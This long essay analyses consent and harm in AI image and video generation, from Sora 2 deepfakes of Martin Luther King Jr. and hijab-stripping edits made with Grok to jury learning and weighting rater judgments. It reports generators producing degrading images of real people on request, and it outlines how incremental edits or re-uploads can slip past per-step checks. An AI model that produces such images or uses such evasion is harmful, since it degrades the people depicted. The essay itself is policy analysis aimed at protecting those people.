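When Sora 2 launched in September 2025, it blocked videos of living people who hadn't registered, but not of the dead. Fortune's *Sora videos of deceased celebrities spark backlash* (2025) describes videos of Tupac Shakur still alive in Cuba and Steve Irwin stabbing the stingray that killed him. Videos of Martin Luther King Jr. spread especially fast. NPR's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after ‘disrespectful depictions’* describes videos of him stealing from a grocery store and speeding away from police. Engadget's *OpenAI suspends Sora depictions of Martin Luther King Jr* (2025) mentions another in which he made monkey noises during his "I Have a Dream" speech.

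King's daughter Bernice asked people to stop, as did Zelda Williams, daughter of the actor Robin Williams, and Ilyasah Shabazz, daughter of Malcolm X. People of Color in Tech (2025) quotes Shabazz calling the videos of her father "deeply disrespectful and hurtful". On 16 October OpenAI and King, Inc., which manages the King estate, announced that OpenAI had paused all videos of King at the estate's request. In their joint statement, they acknowledged a free-speech interest but sided with families, and they allowed other estates to ask for the same treatment. As *Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma* points out, other dead people could still be depicted until their estates asked, so OpenAI had in effect adopted an opt-out rule for the dead.

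The free-speech interest is serious. A teacher might want to recreate a King speech that nobody filmed, and a satirist might want to show King interrupting a politician who quotes him while opposing what he marched for. The pause blocked both uses, along with the videos of King making monkey noises. The estate's control over King's words has had similar effects. Ava DuVernay had to write new speeches for King in her 2014 film *Selma* because the estate had already licensed the real ones to another studio.

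*OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports Bernice King's answer that many of the videos "never rose to the level of free speech. They were foolishness." She added that her father was not an elected official. This second point is a good reply to the argument from power, since nobody needs to mock King to hold a government to account. But foolishness is usually free speech too, and a family that can block foolish videos can also block critical ones.

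In *OpenAI Announces New "Guardrails" for Sora Following Backlash over Historical Figures*, Graves (2025) sympathises with the Kings but fears that powerful people will demand the same veto. Graves is thinking mainly of living politicians, but a dead dictator's heirs would have the same motive, and OpenAI's statement would let them request a veto too.

### What an estate speaks for

An estate that objects to a video could rely on what the dead person wanted, on the family's own distress, or on a property right. These grounds often coincide, as they seem to in King's case, but they justify different powers.

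It may seem odd to treat the objection as King's own, because he can't be upset or lose a job. But several of the philosophers discussed earlier think that the man with the secret lingerie picture wrongs his colleague, even though she never learns of it and so isn't upset. One difference is that she is alive to have a claim. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that some interests, such as an interest in one's reputation, outlast the person who had them. On that view, a racist video made in 2025 can still wrong King, who died in 1968.

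Robin Williams's daughter said that AI videos of him are "NOT what he'd want". She is likely to know his views better than a stranger would, but she may be wrong. Instructions from the person himself are much better evidence, though few people leave them. Williams left a trust that restricted the use of his image for 25 years after his death in 2014. The trust may not cover a fan's unpaid joke, but it shows that he had thought about the subject, and it supports his daughter's statement.

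A case in Arizona shows how easily a relative's belief can pass for the dead person's own view. Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey during a road-rage confrontation in 2021. At the sentencing in 2025, Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, played an AI video in which he appeared to address the court in words she had written. O'Grady (2026) reports in *'Digital resurrection' leaves legal, moral questions to the living* that Wales said she stopped short of having Pelkey forgive Horcasitas because she didn't know whether he would have.

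In the video, however, the AI Pelkey said that he believed in forgiveness, and the judge praised "his obvious forgiveness of Mr. Horcasitas". The judge was attributing to Pelkey a decision to forgive Horcasitas, which the woman who wrote the script says she left out. He then sentenced Horcasitas to ten and a half years, although prosecutors had asked for nine.

An appeals court threw out the sentence in September 2026 but upheld the conviction. Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026) quotes the judges' complaint that the video "erases the interpretive distance" between what the family believed and what the victim would have said. The video included a disclosure that it was AI-generated, but the court held that no disclaimer could cure the problem. Real footage of Pelkey was acceptable. Wales plans to read the same words in her own name at the new hearing.

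The ruling is about fairness to a defendant, which isn't an issue for a memorial video made for the family. But it suggests a limit on what relatives can authorise. They can say what they think the dead person believed, whereas a realistic video in which he says it himself may mislead viewers even if the whole family approved the script.

Relatives can also object on their own behalf. Strangers were sending Zelda Williams videos of her dead father, and she would have reason to object even if he had left no instructions and she had inherited nothing. The harm is to her, and she is the best witness to it. Such harm is a weaker reason to block every depiction, because accurate biographies and documentaries also hurt families. This objection also weakens as the people who knew the dead person die.

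### What heirs can own

American law mostly treats this as a question of property. *Explaining right of publicity* (Rijo, 2026) describes the right of publicity as control over the commercial use of one's name, image, voice and likeness, and counts 35 states that recognised it by 2020. Not all of them extend it past death. In California it lasts for 70 years after a celebrity dies, and Bernice King noted that some states allow up to 100.

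In one of the leading cases, Georgia's highest court in 1982 stopped a company from selling plastic busts of King without permission. It held that the right to control commercial use of a person's image passes to the heirs at death, even if the person, like King, never made money from it.

Heirs who can refuse permission to use a dead person's words or image can also sell that permission. In 2018 the company that handles licensing for Martin Luther King Jr.'s estate allowed Ram to play part of one of his sermons in a Super Bowl advertisement for trucks. Elsewhere in the sermon, King warns his listeners about advertisers who persuade them to buy cars. The King Center, which Bernice King runs, said publicly that neither it nor she had approved the advertisement. The permission was legally valid, but it is hard to believe King would have wanted it.

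It is less clear whether Greta Garbo would have objected to her reappearance. Reuters' *Swedish ball-bearing ad revives Greta Garbo with US, Chinese AI* (2026) describes an advertisement for the manufacturer SKF in which an AI version of the actress, who died in 1990, announces that she is back for her last film. SKF developed it with her estate and family. Garbo left public life for good in 1941, which suggests she would have refused. But one of her first films promoted Swedish companies including SKF, so she might have been amused. The estate's agreement settles who gets paid and who can sue, but not whether she would have consented.

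Property rights are also poorly suited to the Sora videos because they mainly concern commercial use, and someone who makes a video of King robbing a grocery store usually isn't selling anything. Kristelia García, a law professor at Georgetown, told NPR that because publicity and defamation laws vary and may not apply to deepfakes, a company may face "little legal downside" if it waits for complaints. Since 2025, California has let rights holders sue over realistic digital replicas of dead personalities in films and recordings, with exceptions for uses such as satire. This helps the families of people whose likeness has commercial value.

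Suppose instead that someone generates a video of the colleague's late father, a bus driver, begging for money. In many places nobody owns a right of publicity in him, because nobody would have paid for his endorsement. OpenAI's statement uses the phrase "authorized representatives or estate owners". If a provider accepts objections only from such people, his daughter may have trouble proving she qualifies. She has the same grief as Zelda Williams but less chance of being heard. A provider that wants to protect families should accept objections from close relatives whether or not there is anything to inherit.

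### When a community's norms explain the harm

A community can also have a say in an image of a living person. Outsiders sometimes need to know the community's norms to see why an image hurts the person in it. This was true for the woman in leggings, but the reporting form had no place for her to explain it.

Under Australia's Online Safety Act 2021, an image of a person can be intimate because it shows them without religious or cultural attire that they consistently wear in public. This covers a Sikh man without his turban as well as a Muslim woman without her hijab, whether or not someone has altered the image. Such an image becomes a non-consensual intimate image when someone posts it without the person's express, voluntary and informed consent.

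The clause uses the community's norm only to identify what is private. No imam or elder has to confirm that the picture is shameful, and if the woman agrees to the post, the community can't use the clause against her. The protection depends on her own habits, so it doesn't cover a woman from the same community who goes bareheaded.

The clause also has gaps. The person must wear the attire *whenever* she is in public, which may exclude a woman who takes off her hijab at work. The picture must also show her in circumstances where "an ordinary reasonable person" would expect privacy. An edit that removes a hijab from a street photograph still shows her in the street, so it may not meet this test. She could answer that her hair is private wherever she is, but a regulator would have to decide whether an ordinary reasonable person would agree.

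Tenbarge reports in *Grok Is Being Used to Mock and Strip Women in Hijabs* that WIRED reviewed 500 Grok images from 6 to 9 January 2026. In about 5% of them, users had made Grok take religious or cultural clothing off a woman or put it on her, most often saris or modest Islamic dress. One account with more than 180,000 followers told Grok to remove three women's hijabs and dress them in revealing outfits, and the result got more than 700,000 views.

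Many such images show no nudity, so the EU ban doesn't cover them. Mary Anne Franks, who heads the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, told WIRED that their subtlety can make them worse in some ways. A rater who doesn't know what a hijab means to the woman wearing it may see only three women dressed for a party and not recognize the harm.

But the norm doesn't explain every case. In 2024 an account called DignifAI gained more than 50,000 followers by editing photographs of women to add clothes and remove tattoos. The women had reason to object, even if a conservative community might approve of the results, because strangers had again decided how they should look. In both these images and the image of the unveiled woman, someone overrode a woman's choice of clothes. The community's norm helps an outsider understand how much that choice matters to the unveiled woman.

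### When the insult reaches other people

The video of King making monkey noises insults King and also repeats an old racist comparison between Black people and apes. A Black teenager who sees it is one of its targets. She would still have a complaint if King's estate had licensed the video, or if the man at the podium were invented.

She has less reason to object to other King videos. The clip in which he wrestles Malcolm X is disrespectful to both men and painful for their daughters, but it isn't obviously about anyone else. The grocery-store video is harder to judge. A shoplifting joke about a famous person needn't be racist, but NPR lists the King videos' racial stereotypes among the reasons for the complaints, and a viewer who has been followed around shops by security guards will recognise the stereotype here.

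The hijab edits can work in the same way. The man who had the three women's hijabs removed from their picture boasted that Grok "makes Muslim women look normal", a remark about all Muslim women. The Council on American-Islamic Relations, a civil-rights group, linked the trend to hostility towards Islam in general. It could do so without speaking for the three women, who had a separate complaint about the edit to their picture.

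People who object on these grounds are giving evidence. Anyone in the group can give it. Members disagree, as the young Black raters in the DIVE study did, so a provider should ask more than a few of them. No member can waive the complaint for the others. A Black comedian who finds the monkey video funny gives the provider evidence of how it comes across, but that doesn't make it acceptable to the teenager.

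The evidence counts against an image but isn't always enough to stop it. A film about segregation may have to show racist abuse, and a museum may need to reproduce a racist poster to explain it. Courts rarely let members of a large group sue for defamation over an insult to the whole group, partly because such suits would threaten a lot of ordinary argument. A provider isn't bound by that limit, and refusing to make King grunt like an ape takes very little away from public debate.

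### When a community claims the decision

Some communities claim authority over an image regardless of what the person in it wanted. The best-known examples are the protocols of many Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander communities in Australia, where people avoid a dead person's name, voice and image during a period of mourning. The length of mourning and the strictness of the rule vary considerably between communities, and some don't follow the practice at all. Australian broadcasters often warn viewers that a programme may contain images of people who have died, and archives and publishers commonly ask the family or community before using such images.

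For example, after the Yolngu musician Gurrumul died in 2017, newspapers at first called him Dr G. Yunupingu and withheld his picture. He had approved a documentary about his life shortly before he died, but his approval was not enough on its own, and the film came out in 2018 with his family's permission too. The family wanted his name and image used again so that his work would continue to inspire people.

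Unlike a right of publicity, these protocols apply whether or not anyone makes money, protect mourners as well as the dead, and give nobody an authority they can sell. They may also last for a much shorter time. Most are customs and professional guidelines that no court enforces, so they depend on broadcasters, and now the companies that run image generators, choosing to follow them.

A warning gives mourners a chance to look away from an old photograph. It is less adequate for a generated video in which a dead elder speaks and moves, because relatives may object to anyone making the video. A provider can't tell from an uploaded photograph that the person has died, let alone which community is in mourning. But it can act on a request from the family and refuse to animate photographs that a requester says come from a restricted archive.

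### A woman who says yes

A group's authority to object is hardest to defend when the living person in the image has consented. For example, a woman from a strict religious family might upload her own photograph, ask for a portrait of herself bareheaded in an evening dress, like the result, and post it. Leaders of her congregation might then tell the provider that the picture shames them and demand that it refuse such requests.

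Their norms help predict what may happen to her. She may lose friends or face threats at home, and a provider could reasonably remind her that posted pictures spread. But she probably knows those risks better than the provider does, and has decided to take them. The leaders can't say that the picture degrades them either, since it makes no claim about anyone else. Their only remaining argument is that they should decide how she looks. If the provider accepts it, other people will control her image, as DignifAI's users did with the images they altered, except that here her relatives approve.

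A stronger argument for collective authority than this case suggests is that an image may contain things that don't belong to the person in it. On this view, if someone poses in ceremonial paint that only certain people may display, their consent covers their face but not the design. An Australian federal court reached a similar conclusion in 1998 about a painting by John Bulun Bulun, who owned the copyright. The court refused to give his people, the Ganalbingu, a share of the copyright, but held that he owed them a duty not to exploit the work in ways that broke their law and custom.

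They can also question why individual consent should always take priority. For more than a century, outsiders photographed Indigenous people and their ceremonies and took the pictures away to museums. A collector who needs only one willing person can nearly always find one, and the rest of the community has to live with the consequences. On this view, a foreign technology company that recognises only individual consent is applying its own culture's rule, not a neutral one, to people who never adopted it.

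The political philosopher Will Kymlicka distinguishes external protections, which shield a group from outsiders' decisions, from internal restrictions, which limit what its own members may do. A rule that stops a stranger from animating a dead elder or selling pictures of a ceremony is an external protection. Refusing the woman's evening-dress portrait would be an internal restriction, enforced by a company she can't vote out or argue with at a meeting. The reply therefore supports collective authority over the dead and over things a community holds in common, but it doesn't show that anyone else may veto a living adult's picture of herself.

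The distinction doesn't settle what to do if the woman in ceremonial paint asks for the picture herself, because a refusal would protect the design but also restrict her. The provider could offer her the portrait without the paint. That would respect her authority over her face, but she may feel that the paint is as much hers as anyone's.

### Who speaks when members disagree?

Even a small family can disagree about an image, as it can about property. In 2014 Martin Luther King Jr.'s two sons voted to sell his Bible and Nobel medal over Bernice King's objection, and the dispute went to court. A religion with more than a billion followers can't have a single view. The Council on American-Islamic Relations objected to men who removed women's hijabs without asking, while the Iranian government objects to women who take them off by choice. A provider that decided to respect Muslim norms could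 end up following both objections.

The people who answer a company's email may not be typical of the group they speak for. The political theorist Susan Moller Okin argued in the 1990s that a cultural group's spokesmen are often its older men, and that special rights for a group should not be negotiated unless its women, especially its younger women, are fully represented. The women whose pictures Grok altered in the hijab edits have more at stake than any organisation, but they are also the people a spokesman could most easily leave out.

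Defenders of collective authority answer that disagreement is normal wherever people govern themselves. A country doesn't lose the right to make its own laws to a foreign company just because its citizens are divided. Some communities also have clear rules about who decides. In many Aboriginal communities, particular relatives or custodians are responsible for a dead person's image or for a design, and a member who disagrees knows whom to approach. Black Americans and Muslims, as groups, have no equivalent procedure, so an advocacy group can report that an image insults them but can't permit or forbid it on their behalf.

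When custodians disagree, the provider has to decide what to do until they settle it. Waiting is usually safer for a dead elder, since the family can allow the video next year but can't undo its effect on the mourners. But making the woman who wants her portrait wait until her congregation agrees amounts to refusing her.

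## How can conflicting judgments be turned into one rule?

An image generator has to answer each request within seconds, so its provider needs a rule worked out in advance. One obvious approach is to ask people to rate how harmful a picture is, combine their ratings, and refuse to generate it if the combined rating is too high.

Suppose scores run from 0 (harmless) to 10 (extremely harmful), and the provider refuses anything that scores 5 or more. The provider tests the rule on a panel of 12 people: the requester, eight viewers, the depicted person and two members of the depicted person's community. It couldn't assemble such a panel for every request, but a trial shows how a rule treats typical cases.

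### Four ways to combine the scores

Averaging all panel members' judgments with equal weight is easy to explain, but the viewers then dominate the result simply because the provider recruited eight of them.

Giving each party equal weight avoids that problem. The provider averages the scores within each party, then averages the four results, so eight viewers together count as much as one depicted person.

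Weighting by stake gives more influence to people with more to lose. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026) says the purpose is to prevent a large group with little exposure to a decision from overriding a small group that bears its consequences. In this example, the depicted person gets 50% of the weight, the viewers and the community get 20% each, and the requester gets 10%.

A veto lets one party block the picture. It protects its holder completely, but the more people have one, the more pictures are likely to be refused. If five viewers each had a 20% chance of objecting, independently of one another, and a single objection were enough, the provider would refuse about 67% of such pictures.

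### One formula, two pictures

These scores are invented. For the picture of the colleague in lingerie, the requester gives 0, the viewers 3, the colleague 10 and two other women in the office 6. For the picture of the minister in a hospital bed, the requester gives 0, the viewers 2, the minister 9 and two members of the minister's minority 3.

For the colleague's picture, counting each person equally gives an average of (0 + 8 × 3 + 10 + 2 × 6) ÷ 12, or about 3.8. Weighting the scores by stake gives 0.1 × 0 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.2 × 6, or 6.8.

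| Method | Colleague in lingerie | Minister in hospital bed |
|---|---|---|
| Average over heads | 3.8: make it | 2.6: make it |
| Equal weight for each party | 4.75: make it | 3.5: make it |
| Weight by stake | 6.8: refuse | 5.5: refuse |
| Veto for the depicted person | Refuse | Refuse |

Of the three averages, only the one weighted by stake rules out the lingerie picture, and it rules out the satire as well. A veto also rules out both.

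The provider could adjust the weights until the two pictures got different results. With 10% for the requester and 30% for each of the other parties, the colleague's picture scores 5.7 and the minister's 4.2. But the colleague's protection would then depend on other people's ratings. If the women in the office gave her picture 3 instead of 6, its score would fall to 4.8, and the generator would make it even though she had objected as strongly as the scale allows.

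No single set of weights can make the colleague's refusal final without doing the same for the minister's. If the depicted person has at least half the weight, their score of 10 is enough to reach the threshold, so a minister can stop any satire by giving it a 10. If the depicted person has less than half the weight, the others can overrule the colleague by giving low enough scores.

The averages also depend on choices that have nothing to do with the picture. If the panel had one viewer instead of eight, the average over heads for the colleague's picture would be exactly 5, and the provider would refuse it. The equal-party average would also rise to 5 if the provider counted women in the office and members of her church as two separate communities, each scoring 6.

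Averaging also assumes that one person's 6 means the same as another's. Even a single person's score depends on the question. Wang and colleagues found that the DIVE raters scored harm to others higher, on average, than harm to themselves. *The Axiom of Consent* adds that people may exaggerate their stakes, and that some stakes may not fit on a common scale. A satirist's freedom to criticise and a woman's control over her body are plausible examples.

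Ranking the options instead of scoring them has its own difficulties. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) discusses a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. It concerns rules that combine people's rankings of three or more options into one consistent group ranking, whatever those people prefer. Arrow proved that if such a rule follows every unanimous preference, and compares two options using only how people rank those two, then one person's preferences always decide the group's. The theorem doesn't apply when a provider can only make or refuse a picture, but it does once the system can also offer a cartoon or a labelled version.

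Companies that train AI models on people's ratings face similar problems. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys proofs that some of these training methods violate conditions that a fair way of combining preferences should meet.

### How jury learning works

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a policy maker should choose openly whose judgments an automated classifier follows. A standard classifier learns from the majority or average rating, so it tends to reproduce the views of the largest group of raters.

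Their system first learns to predict how each rater would score something that nobody has rated yet. The researchers trained it on online comments that Kumar and colleagues had collected, which raters had scored from 0 to 4 for toxicity. The model predicts a rater's score from the text of the comment, the rater's demographic groups and the rater's past scores.

The policy maker then describes who should fill 12 jury seats, for example six women and six men, divided evenly among four ethnic groups. The system picks raters who fit the description, predicts their scores and averages them. Since many combinations of raters could fill the same seats, it repeats this with many juries and uses the median result.

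The system also reports how often the verdict changes from one jury to another. A policy maker might learn that 85% of the juries would call a comment toxic and 15% would not. The system can find the smallest change to the jury's seats that would reverse the verdict.

Information about individual raters improved predictions more than information about their groups. The model's predictions of individual scores were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.81 for a version given only raters' groups and 0.90 for a standard classifier given no information about raters.

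Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries for an imaginary platform, and could analyse 16 of the designs. The moderators gave non-White jurors 2.9 times their share in the original data. On average, the juries reversed 13.6% of a standard classifier's verdicts. The reversals tended to involve comments on which the original raters had disagreed more.

The method could be adapted to images, and the seats can vary with the content. A provider could seat more women for sexual edits and more members of the minister's minority for the hospital-bed picture. But the colleague has never rated anything for the provider, so the system can't predict her score. Simulating twelve women of her age would show what women like her think of the picture, but not whether she permits it.

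### Someone still has to choose the jury

Later systems predict raters' scores more accurately. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) presents a neural network whose parts specialise in different demographic groups. On Kumar's comments, it beat jury learning for every group examined.

Xu and colleagues also asked a language model to write ratings as if it were a person from a particular group. These ratings matched real people's moderately well. A provider with few raters from the minister's minority might want to use such ratings, but it would then be relying on a model's guess instead of the community's own judgment.

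In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) asks simulated jurors to rank several possible answers, then combines their rankings using a voting rule. When all the jurors came from the same imagined century, four voting rules chose the same answer in seven of nine cases. With jurors from three centuries, the rules agreed on only one of three questions. Freedman invented the jurors' values, so the experiment is only an illustration, but it suggests that the voting rule matters most when a jury is divided.

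Someone still has to decide who sits on the jury. Chen and Lee (2026), in *Whose Judgments Count?*, used Kumar's data to simulate teams of 20 moderators with different mixes of people. They measured how much each team's comment removals would reduce the toxicity that each group perceives. As the share of men on the team rose from 10% to 90%, the reduction for women fell from 22.5% to 12%.

A team that mirrors the population doesn't protect everyone equally either. Lesbian, gay and bisexual users were less protected than other users until more than about 40% of the team was lesbian, gay or bisexual. Groups also generally benefited from having more members on the team under other decision rules, including one that removed a comment if any of five moderators objected.

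Adding members of a targeted group to a jury won't always make it stricter, because they can also correct outsiders who take offence on the group's behalf. In *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025), members of eight groups and outsiders rated 6,822 posts about those groups. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of the posts. Outsiders more often called a post toxic, except on posts about Asian people, where they more often missed harm that members saw.

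A provider can steer a jury even after fixing its membership. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who is stricter about health, and Bob, who is stricter about politics. An organiser who wants more "unsafe" verdicts sends the health question to Alice and the political one to Bob. Both answer honestly and do the same amount of work as before. In one test on conversations with AI systems, such assignments raised the share of answers the trained model flagged as unsafe from about 16% to 72%. The effect was much smaller in the other tests, and uncertain in one of them. An outside auditor would therefore need to know who judged which pictures as well as who was on the panel.

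One remedy is to let opposing sides choose the jurors. *Selecting Proportional Juries* (2026) examines proposals to let each side in an American trial pick some of the jury, instead of only rejecting people it dislikes. For a provider's panel, a group that supports victims of sexual fakes could choose half the members and a satirists' association the other half. This would make it harder for the provider to pick only people who agree with it, though the provider would still choose the two organisations.

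*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) asks why raters' judgments should count. Raters may be applying the company's own views to new cases, supplying evidence, or exercising authority as representatives of the public. Coyne puts jury learning in the last group because it is about who should decide. If a company claims to defer to such a panel but keeps control of the outcome, Coyne calls this "responsibility laundering". Gordon and colleagues likewise warn that a platform could use a jury to avoid blame, and insist that the platform remains responsible for what its classifier does.

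According to Coyne, raters can have authority only if they represent the population and the company agrees to be bound by their judgments. A panel that meets these conditions might be entitled to decide how much gore a generator should show. It is hard to see how the panel could also be entitled to decide what happens to the colleague's face, since she never agreed to that. Coyne recommends separate procedures for different kinds of questions, and the two test pictures seem to need them.

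### Different standing for different kinds of image

A provider can identify what kind of picture it has before asking anyone to score it. *The Axiom of Consent* supports this order. If a right shouldn't be traded against other people's interests, it should limit the available options before anyone adds up the scores.

In its simplest form, the rule lets the depicted person veto sexual images but not satire. Sexual images are prohibited unless she consents, so she doesn't have to find a request for such an image and object to it. Her consent should be explicit and specific to that image, as under the EU ban.

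Under this rule, the provider refuses the lingerie picture because the colleague hasn't agreed, and the viewers' 3 makes no difference. For the hospital-bed picture, the minister's 9 counts as evidence alongside everyone else's scores. If the parties get equal weight, the result is 3.5 and the provider makes the picture.

The provider should still find out why the minister gave a 9, because an average harm score would hide the reason. If the minister thinks voters will mistake the picture for a photograph, a visible label may be enough.

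### Swimwear

Many pictures are not obviously sexual or non-sexual. Swimwear replacements appeared in 5.2% of the sexualised Grok conversations that Fontana and colleagues confirmed. Three of the researchers independently checked a sample of conversations and sometimes disagreed about whether a picture was intimate, or whether an edit had made it more intimate.

A rule works better if it depends on what the edit changes rather than on which garments appear. Brightening the sky over a woman in a bikini exposes nothing new, but replacing the suit in a colleague's staff portrait with a bikini undresses her, so the second edit should need her consent. A rule about garments would have to either count bikinis as sexual, which would stop a family from brightening its own beach photographs, or not count them, which would allow the edit to the colleague's portrait.

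Each edited picture has to be compared with the original photograph. About three quarters of the confirmed Grok conversations combined two or more kinds of edit, such as a new outfit and a new pose. A user who edits a photograph to open one button, then shorten a skirt, then make the fabric sheer could pass a test that compares each picture only with the previous one. The user could also download a partly edited picture and upload it as a new original, and the provider may not notice.

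This test blocks some harmless requests. A woman who wants to see how a swimsuit would look on her may have only an ordinary photograph of herself, and the provider can't tell that she is the person in it. A shop's fitting app could take a live picture of her instead of accepting an upload. That is more trouble for her, but it is much better evidence that the picture shows the person using the app than a ticked box would be.

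A harder case is a satirist who wants the minister in swimming trunks on a sun lounger, with patients queuing behind. The joke is about taking a holiday during a crisis and the pose isn't sexual, but an edit that starts from an official portrait undresses a real person. A strict reading gives the minister a veto over fair criticism. The provider could offer a shirt and shorts, which would keep the joke. If newspapers have already photographed the minister in trunks, the satirist can start from one of those pictures, so that the edit exposes nothing new.

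### Mocking a private person

Suppose the man asks instead for a realistic picture of his colleague asleep at her desk, drooling, to post in the office chat. It isn't sexual, and he says it is satire. If the rule had only two categories of image, the provider would have to deny her a veto.

The case for satire depends on whether the target has done something in public that people need to discuss. The colleague hasn't, so calling the picture satire shouldn't reduce her say over it. But requiring her consent in advance for every non-sexual picture would rule out a surprise birthday card from her friends. An opt-out fits better because her friends can make the card, and she can stop pictures she dislikes once she knows about them.

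Her objection comes too late if the whole office has already seen the picture, so the provider also has to estimate the harm beforehand. A weighted average is useful for this estimate because no single party's judgment decides the outcome. Suppose the requester rates the harm of the desk picture 0, the viewers rate it 2 and the other women in the office rate it 4, and the provider predicts that the colleague would rate it 8. With the stake weights used earlier, the average is 5.2 and the provider refuses. If it predicts 7, the average is 4.7 and it makes the picture.

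A one-point difference in a guess about an absent woman decides the result, so the provider shouldn't treat the number as precise. What the man says may be better evidence. If he writes that she is shy and will hate the image, the provider can refuse without calculating anything.

### A father at a wedding

A rule that always required the depicted person's consent would block memorial pictures of people who have died. For example, a woman could not upload a photograph of her late father and have the generator place him beside her in her wedding portrait.

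Weighting by stake doesn't help, because somebody has to judge on behalf of the father, who has half the weight, and the formula doesn't determine who. Suppose the daughter rates the picture's harm at 0, the viewers at 1 and the wider family at 3, while her brother finds it ghoulish and rates it at 9. If the brother speaks for their father, the total is 5.3 and the provider refuses, but if the daughter does, the total is 0.8.

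For an ordinary memorial portrait, the provider can accept a close relative's request without proof of the relationship, since a stranger who lied to get such a picture would usually do little damage. The brother should be able to object, and the provider could then stop making new pictures until the family has talked. It shouldn't extend this permission to sexual images, because nobody can consent on the father's behalf. It should also be more careful with a video of him giving a speech, since the guests might mistake his daughter's script for his own views.

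### Misused vetoes and unproven consent

People will try to stretch any veto. A minister who can block sexual images but not satire has a reason to call a satirical image of them in a hospital gown intimate. The provider has to check that the image belongs to the category, not just accept the complainant's description. It also has to check when a man claims that his picture of a colleague is satire.

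The default determines whether a dishonest person gains more by faking consent or by faking an objection. Under an opt-in rule for sexual images, a false objection achieves nothing because the provider would refuse anyway, so a dishonest requester has to fake consent. Under an opt-out rule for ordinary pictures, somebody could block a rival's publicity photographs by objecting in the rival's name. The provider can let the rival reverse that block, but it can't retrieve a sexual image it made because of faked consent.

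A group picture gives more people a veto. If 20 wedding guests each had an independent 5% chance of objecting to an edited group photograph, the chance of at least one objection would be 64%. For an ordinary picture, the provider can blur or crop out the guest who objects and leave the rest.

A consent requirement also achieves little if nobody has to show that they have met it. The model-sharing site Hugging Face prohibits content published without the explicit consent of the people it represents. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) examined the descriptions of models of identifiable people and found that none mentioned those people's consent. Some of them may have agreed, but a visitor to the site couldn't tell.

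For sexual images, the provider needs the depicted person to agree through a channel the requester doesn't control. If it can't arrange that, it should refuse.

### Who decides the category?

Once the kind of image determines whose judgment counts, people will argue about how to classify the image instead of its harm score. The requester and the depicted person can both give evidence about the classification, but each has an obvious interest in the answer, so the decision falls to the provider, within whatever limits the law sets.

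Fontana and colleagues' annotators agreed more on whether a user had asked for a sexualised image of a real person (about 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement) than on whether the target was a celebrity, a politician, a private individual or someone else (0.44). They often disagreed about whether someone was a private individual or a content creator. This is another reason to ask whether a picture comments on something the person did in public, rather than whether the person is famous.

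The provider can get help writing the definitions. Coyne thinks questions about what a community finds offensive call for evidence of its views, while politically contested questions call for a representative panel with some authority. A panel could then decide in advance how realistic political satire may be, and staff would apply its decision. If a panel also helps define sexual images, Chen and Lee's results suggest giving some minorities more seats than their share of the population, because Black users and lesbian, gay and bisexual users remained the least protected even when the team mirrored the population. Such a team protected women more than men, so the results don't support extra seats for women.

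Jury learning could then help with individual pictures. If 95 of 100 simulated juries classify an edit as undressing someone, the provider can act on that immediately. If they split 55 to 45, it can send the request to a human reviewer or refuse it until someone has reviewed it. Gordon and colleagues would also have the provider publish the make-up of its jury and let outsiders try different ones, so that critics could see which verdicts depend on who is on the jury.

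Some pictures will still be doubtful after that, so the provider needs a default. If it can't tell whether an edit is sexual, it should treat it as sexual, because going without the picture would hurt the man less than the picture would hurt his colleague. If it can't tell whether a non-sexual picture of a minister is satire or an attempt to deceive, it can usually make the picture with a label that viewers will notice. That default is harder to defend in the last days before an election, when the minister has little time to reply.
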